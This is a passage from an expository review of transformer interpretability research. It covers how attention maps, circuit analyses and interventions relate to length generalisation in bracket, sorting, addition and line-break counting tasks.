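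Wen and colleagues trained their models on strings shorter than 28 tokens, with two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting closing brackets. Their attention maps varied with the seed, the learning rate and the way the first layer represented brackets. Most maps were not stack-like, but Wen and colleagues give no percentage, so it isn't known how often training produces the expected pattern. In some bracket models, attention reveals which rule the model follows, as the next section describes.

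The difference between two seeds is measured here as the sum of the squared differences between their attention maps. For 40 standard two-layer models on a 16-bracket string, the average was 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random maps. These averages are weaker evidence of variety than the comparison with random maps suggests, because random maps are diffuse, which keeps the differences between them small, and moving all the attention in one row from one key to another already adds 2. In models trained on incomplete strings, the average without positional encoding was 14.51, because some seeds attended mostly to the current bracket and others to the start of the string. With a restricted first layer, the average was only 0.34.

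Wen and colleagues also measured how far each model was from meeting the balance condition, and tested the models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Among models trained on complete strings, those with greater imbalance tended to be less accurate at these lengths, but this was not true of models trained on incomplete strings. Adding a training penalty for outputs that changed when balanced brackets were placed in front of the string improved length generalisation in both cases. A model must meet the balance condition to perform perfectly at every length, but among imperfect models, those closer to meeting it are not reliably more accurate.

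### Simplified views that fail on new inputs

The stack-like map did appear in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024). The paper's two-layer models learned 20 types of brackets nested up to ten deep. The second layer attended mainly to the last unmatched opening bracket, and plots of its query and key vectors suggested that it found this bracket by matching depths.

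Such plots show only a few of the directions in which the vectors vary. Friedman and colleagues tested whether those directions were enough by building a simplified model. They reduced the second layer's query and key vectors, which had 32 numbers each, to the four directions that varied most in a sample of training strings. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time. They differed considerably on new structures, where the original was almost perfect. Someone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

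Keeping eight directions still caused errors at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The simplified vectors distinguished odd from even depths but blurred finer differences.

Another simplification gave all the attention in each row to the key with the highest weight. A researcher makes the same simplification when reading only the peak of an attention row or the mode of a positional histogram. The simplified model matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better. In some of these cases, the original's peak was on the right bracket but too much attention went elsewhere, so a plot of the peaks would have overestimated how well the original generalised.

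Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. One head behaved like an induction head and helped repeat names from earlier in the code. With its query and key vectors reduced from 64 to 16 directions, the model made the same prediction as before on 75% of characters in repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. They also trained models on SCAN, the command-translation task, with examples of up to 26 tokens and tested them on examples of up to 40. The simplified versions were again less faithful on the longer examples, but only slightly. They found no such gap for more deeply nested Java code, or for a SCAN test with new combinations of a familiar verb.

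Later studies extend this concern to circuits, sets of components that researchers select for reproducing a behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how the circuit can change substantially when researchers replace their examples with equivalent ones. A circuit that looks faithful on the examples used to find it may also fail on others.

### Reading all the components together

One could reply that these cases only count against partial readings. Wen and colleagues direct their criticism at methods that examine one component at a time. They prove that whichever single weight matrix a researcher inspects, two transformers can share it and still behave differently, but they accept that analysing a model's circuits as a whole may still work. If researchers read the attention scores, value vectors and later networks together, perhaps only one algorithm would fit.

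The sorting study partly supports this reply. Attention maps, ablations, forced attention and specially chosen lists together produced an explanation of why one kind of model fails on longer inputs. But models of the same kind still differed internally, and the label "two-stage" hides this. In 13 of the 15 two-stage models, the second layer's attention depended almost entirely on the output of the network in the first layer. In the other two, it also used information that had bypassed that network.

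Research on modular addition shows that a fuller reading can also merge two apparent algorithms into one. In this task, a model adds two numbers and starts again from 0 after reaching, for example, 59. Small networks learn to represent each number as an angle on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that they then use one of two algorithms. The "Clock" uses learned attention to multiply the coordinates, which adds the angles. The "Pizza" works with constant attention, which simply averages the coordinates:

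$$\frac{\cos ka+\cos kb}{2}=\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2}$$

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the network after the attention step then doubles the angle $k(a+b)/2$ to recover the sum. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They grouped all the neurons that take part in each representation, compared the representations' shapes across hundreds of circuits, and found the shapes equivalent with constant and with learned attention. By their account, models with quite different attention maps run the same algorithm, so whether two models count as using different algorithms depends partly on how much detail we include in the word "algorithm".

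Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the reply more directly, using networks without attention that were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose states matched each algorithm's steps, even when they altered those states. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

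When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

These results show that a complete reading can leave more than one explanation. They are less decisive for length generalisation because XOR has only four inputs, so two explanations can't be compared on longer ones. In the example with eight a's, the two rules predict different outputs for a string of 32 letters. If two explanations predict the same output at every length, we don't need to choose between them to decide whether the model has learned a procedure.

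A theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The evidence from trained language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If the same is true of small models, and their confidence falls on inputs longer than those in training, alternative explanations may be most common at the lengths that matter most here.

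## Predicting behaviour from attention and testing its causes

A model's attention maps may help to predict what it will do on new inputs even when several explanations fit it equally well, because prediction needs only a reliable link between an attention pattern and later behaviour. An explanation also claims that the pattern helps to produce the behaviour, so testing it means changing the attention and checking whether the output changes as expected.

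### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that use an attention layer to classify texts or answer questions. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. For one negative film review, the prediction stayed the same whether the attention was on "waste" or on "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They succeeded in training complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, but the attention differed less than in the original experiments.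 Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. With all weights equal, the score of a news classifier fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible to a reader or faithful to the model's computation.

In a recurrent network, each word's vector already contains information about the surrounding words, so attending to a neighbour may work almost as well as attending to the word itself. A neighbour cannot substitute in this way in a one-layer copying transformer, because each value vector comes from a single token. In deeper transformers, earlier layers mix information across tokens, so the substitution may work there too.

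### Forecasting which rule a model follows

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$. Two rules for accepting a string of length $n$ fit all the training data:

$$\text{counting: } o(n)=c(n)$$

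$$\text{nesting: } o(n)=c(n)\ \text{ and }\ o(j)\ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j$$

The rules give the same answer on every training string because each string is either properly nested or has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They give different answers on strings such as ) (, which has one of each but the closing bracket comes first. Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 such strings. A model that rejects them all follows the nesting rule.

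The models had one to three layers and differed in the number of heads, weight decay, initial weights and data order. All were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On the test strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule predicts, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, rejected a string if it began with a closing bracket. That heuristic would score only 75% on familiar strings, so these models must have used another method on those. Many other one-layer models seem to have followed the heuristic temporarily during training. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the finished models override it only on familiar inputs.

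To predict a model's rule, Li and colleagues looked at the attention from the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. They call position $j$ a violation if the string through $j$ has fewer opening brackets, $o(j)$, than closing brackets, $c(j)$. In `()))()`, the running difference $o(j)-c(j)$ is 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, −2, so the last four positions are violations. A head tracks violations in a string if a threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on the other brackets, whichever group gets more attention. They call a head hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both groups. The prediction uses only strings like those in training.

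Li and colleagues counted a model as following the nesting rule if it rejected more than half of the test strings. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule by this measure. Looking for the head would still miss many rule-following models, since only 68% of them had one.

They also predicted the rule for models left out of the fitting. The table gives the chance that a predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

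| Predictor | Same training settings as the fitted models | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor when other models with the same settings were available for comparison. Otherwise, attention was more informative. The general statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position attended to, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads even though they ignore bracket structure. The interpretable pattern therefore had no special predictive power, although it has the advantage that a person can see why it might indicate nesting.

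A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question starts with "Does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A model that moves the first auxiliary would start with "Doesn't". The training sentences fitted both rules. The sign of the correct rule was an attention head that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences. This is only modestly above the share for all 79 models, which the reported figures imply was about 67%. Among the 20 models without such a head, the share was about 40%.

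Neither experiment tests length generalisation. The bracket strings had up to 40 symbols in both training and testing, so the forecast was about which of two rules a model would follow. It also required many models, because a link between heads and rules cannot be seen in a single model. The sorting study in the previous section comes closer to forecasting length generalisation, because its two kinds of model already attended differently at the training length.

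### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

Almost all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. To find out what these heads contribute, Li and colleagues made attention uniform in every head of a model at once, so that each position attended equally to itself and all earlier ones.

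Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the test strings, which suggests that their attention had supported the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so their attention had hindered the rule that its pattern predicted. Flattening one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

The contrast depends on how the heads are sorted. For this comparison, Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on the test strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations. When they sorted heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, flattening tended to lower test accuracy for both types. The heads used for the forecast are therefore not exactly the ones that opposed the rule on the test strings.

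On familiar strings, flattening reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The correlation between its effects on familiar and on test strings was 0.24, so testing only familiar strings would have revealed little about its effect on the test strings. Wen and colleagues showed that models can match brackets with uniform attention, which may be one reason accuracy fell so little. Li and colleagues suggest that models contain backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If the same is true of longer inputs, an ablation at length 40 is weak evidence of what the model relies on at length 80, and researchers need to repeat it at the longer length.

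In the question models, flattening the relevant heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the attention pattern had little effect. Li and colleagues therefore present the opposing heads in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, but do not claim they are common.

They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. Dyeing the hair would not change the tolerance, but hair colour can still help predict it.

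### Predicting errors from the features a model uses

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue for basing predictions on causes in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. (The first author is not the Huang of the C-RASP theorem.) They worked mainly with Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict whether each of its answers would be right.

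Their method starts from a description of how the model solves a task, with named intermediate variables. In one task, the model has to decide whether a price lies in a given range. A variable might record whether the price is above the lower limit. A search procedure finds the directions inside the model that hold this variable, collected in a matrix $Q$. The researchers can then take the variable's value from one input and insert it into the model's internal vector for another:

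$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{test}}$$

Everything else about the base input stays the same. Suppose the model correctly answers "no" for a base input with a price of 3 and a range from 5 to 10. The test input has a price of 9 and a range from 4 to 12, so its variable should have the value "above the lower limit". Inserting that value into the base input should change the answer to "yes". If the answer changes as expected for many base inputs, the model has probably computed the variable properly on the test input, and Huang and colleagues predict that its answer there is right. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

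They tested the method on five tasks, each changed in two ways that made the model less accurate. It was the best predictor in eight of the ten cases, and on average it scored 13.84% higher than earlier methods. When they changed the currency format in the price task, for example, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 (on the same kind of scale as the table above), while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.63. Features that played no causal role often predicted correctness well on familiar inputs, but few still did on changed ones.

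However, some features in early layers had large causal effects on the output but were poor predictors. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. The method also requires prior knowledge of how the model solves the task. On multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, where little was known about this, the method did no better on familiar inputs than the model's confidence. Only one of the ten changes was an increase in length, and it lowered the model's accuracy only from 97% to 96%, so the study provides little evidence about length generalisation.

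The case for predicting behaviour from attention patterns alone is that researchers only need to observe the model on ordinary inputs. An ablation test would have led a researcher to discard sign-matching heads, even though they were a useful indicator of the nesting rule. Researchers can use such an indicator without first working out what every component does.

On the other hand, a sign's reliability depends on the population of models in which researchers found it. Someone who has trained a single model of a new design has no such population in which to check the sign, and the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings shows how much less reliable a sign can become when the design changes. A variable that the model actually uses, by contrast, should stay informative as long as the model solves the task in the same way.

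The results are compatible, because Li's group predicted which rule a model follows and Huang's group predicted which answers of one model are right. Researchers can try both approaches on copying or addition. Training 50 small copying models takes little compute, and researchers know in advance which position each symbol should come from.

### Interventions with a predicted wrong answer

Flattening attention shows whether a model needs uneven attention, but not whether it needs a particular peak. It is also a harsher change on longer inputs, since each key gets 1/16 of the weight at length 16 and 1/48 at length 48. Replacing a head's map with its average over many inputs is gentler. This hardly affects a head that always attends three places back, because its average map is the same as its usual one, but a head that matches content loses its pattern. Comparing the two ablations therefore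 helps to distinguish heads that attend by position from heads that attend by content.

Any sufficiently disruptive change lowers accuracy, so a drop is weak evidence for a specific explanation. Correctly predicting the exact wrong output is more convincing. For example, if a model copies the symbol from three places back, its head should attend to k after g k b r m. If we swap the attention weights of k and b in the last row of the map, the model should output b. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, a random error would produce b only about 5% of the time. Swapping the weights leaves their sizes unchanged, so the result can't be due to sharper or flatter attention. If the model still outputs k, the symbol reaches the output by another route. The forced-attention tests on sorting models relied on the same idea.

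A positional histogram allows an even more specific prediction. Suppose a PRISM model reverses g k b r m, and one of its cursors steps backwards through positions 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Just before the model outputs the third symbol, we shift the cursor's histogram by one place. The predicted output depends on the direction of the shift and on whether we undo it afterwards.

| Shift before the third symbol | Positions the cursor should visit | Predicted output |
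|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | m r b k g |
| One place towards the start | 5, 4, 2, 1 | m r k g |
| One place towards the end | 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | m r r b k g |
| One place towards the start, then undone | 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 | m r k k g |

The shift preserves the histogram's shape, so the cursor's position is no less certain. A good control is to shift the histograms of the matching key cursor by the same amount. The output should then stay correct, except near the ends of the position range, because the comparison between query and key depends only on the distance between them.

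The prediction could fail even if the model does use the cursor. A head usually combines four cursors, and the other three may outweigh the shifted one. The recurrent network that sets the gates also reads the model's own output, so a wrong symbol could affect later moves. If stopping depends on a separate count, the model might add an extra symbol after m r k g. Teacher forcing avoids the last two problems if the researcher checks only the next symbol.

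### Extending a learned pattern to longer inputs

Researchers can also supply a correct attention pattern where the model lacks one, instead of disturbing one it already has. Duan and colleagues used their averages of attention along lines, described earlier, to build a correction for longer inputs. Their models had trained on numbers of about six digits. When one model added 1 to a 20-digit number, its attention followed the right line for the last six digits and then left it, and the output went wrong at the same place.

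Their method, Attention Bias Calibration, takes the average score $d_\ell$ of each line $\ell$ in the trained model's map and extends the strong lines across a larger map. The bias for query $i$ and key $j$ on that line is

$$B_{ij}=\begin{cases}d_\ell-d_{\max}&\text{if this is above a threshold}\\-\infty&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the score of the strongest line. A cell on several lines gets the highest of its values. A bias of $-\infty$ reduces a key's attention weight to zero, so a head can attend only along the lines that passed the threshold. Heads without any strong line get no bias. Duan and colleagues then trained a new model on the same short numbers, with this bias added to its attention scores.

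At 60 digits, the calibrated models were 100% accurate at adding one and at multiplying by a single digit, and 99.8% accurate at adding two numbers. Ordinary models with sine-wave positions or RoPE scored 0% on all three tasks at 10 digits. The calibrated models had trained only on short problems, so whatever they had learned about digits and carries must have worked at ten times the training length once attention was restricted to the right lines.

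This is strong evidence that attention was a major obstacle, but it doesn't show that the original model had learned how to add long numbers. To show that, Duan and colleagues would have had to add the bias to the original model without retraining it. The bias also both directs attention to the right places and prevents attention dilution by removing nearly all competing keys. A bias that only raised the scores on the right lines would help to separate these effects.

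The researchers supplied the assumption that lines should continue straight. A pattern that stops after six digits fits the short numbers equally well, so the 100% accuracy at 60 digits depends on this assumption as well as on the model. *Attention Bias as an Inductive Bias*, a later version of the paper, likewise attributes the ordinary model's failure to a lack of suitable built-in assumptions. The method would not work for sorting, which has no fixed line to extend.

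Calibration also needs a pattern to extend, and on parity it had none because the ordinary model failed even at the trained lengths. When Duan and colleagues instead set narrow attention windows by hand and had the model write out a running parity, it was 100% accurate at ten times the training length.

Hand-drawn attention windows gave a less clear result for addition. With sine-wave positions, accuracy still fell to 0% at 10 digits, although each step could attend to only a few nearby tokens. It reached 100% at 60 digits when the position numbers repeated every three tokens, and 99% with no positions. Unfamiliar position vectors therefore caused errors even when attention was confined to the right area. The model may have attended to the wrong token within the window, or a later step may have failed. Duan and colleagues argue that the right attention is all these tasks need, but this experiment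 leaves room for doubt, as does Kruthoff's addition model, which mostly failed despite correct attention.

### Counting characters in a large language model

Most of these interventions involve small models built for a single task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) instead studies position tracking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic language model. When a text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict the line breaks. It receives tokens of varying length and no character counts, so it must estimate how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word fits.

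Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 simple classifiers, one for each possible count, to read the number of characters from the model's internal vectors. The typical error was about five characters. Together, the classifiers give a probability distribution over counts, much like a positional histogram, but the researchers constructed it from outside the model, whereas PRISM's histogram is part of the model. The average vectors for the 150 counts lie close to a twisting curve that fits in only six dimensions.

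To check that the model uses this curve, the researchers removed those six dimensions. Predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. They then altered the count directly. In one text with a limit of 50 characters, the last line had reached 42 and the next word was "aluminum", which needed ten more characters with its full stop. The model correctly predicted a line break. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for another count $c$:

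$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

A perfect counter would stop breaking the line once $c$ was 40 or less. Changing the count this way, within the six dimensions alone, changed whether the model broke the line. This is the closest equivalent in a large model to shifting a cursor's histogram.

The model detects the end of a line by comparing the current character count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the line-break tokens. Certain heads attend to the previous line break when the count is slightly below that width. Each head matches every count with a slightly larger width, so it works for many line widths. The model needs several heads with different offsets to get a usable estimate of the characters left, because a single head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Anyone who examined only one head's attention map would therefore underestimate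 the model's precision.

The experiments used line widths from 15 to 150 characters, and text with lines of these widths is common in training data. The results therefore show how the model tracks position at familiar widths, but not whether its method works at widths it has never seen. The model's position estimates also become less precise as the character count grows.

Gurnee and colleagues did, however, use attention to find inputs on which the counting would fail. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in code diffs they attended instead to @@, which separates sections there. The researchers predicted that @@ would disturb the count in ordinary prose too. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" text without changing the line lengths, the heads attended to both @@ and the line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly.

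To see whether any odd insertion would do the same, they tried 180 pairs of characters. The probability of a line break was 0.79 in the original text. Most pairs lowered it moderately, and a line break remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs, mostly from code, lowered it far more. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.
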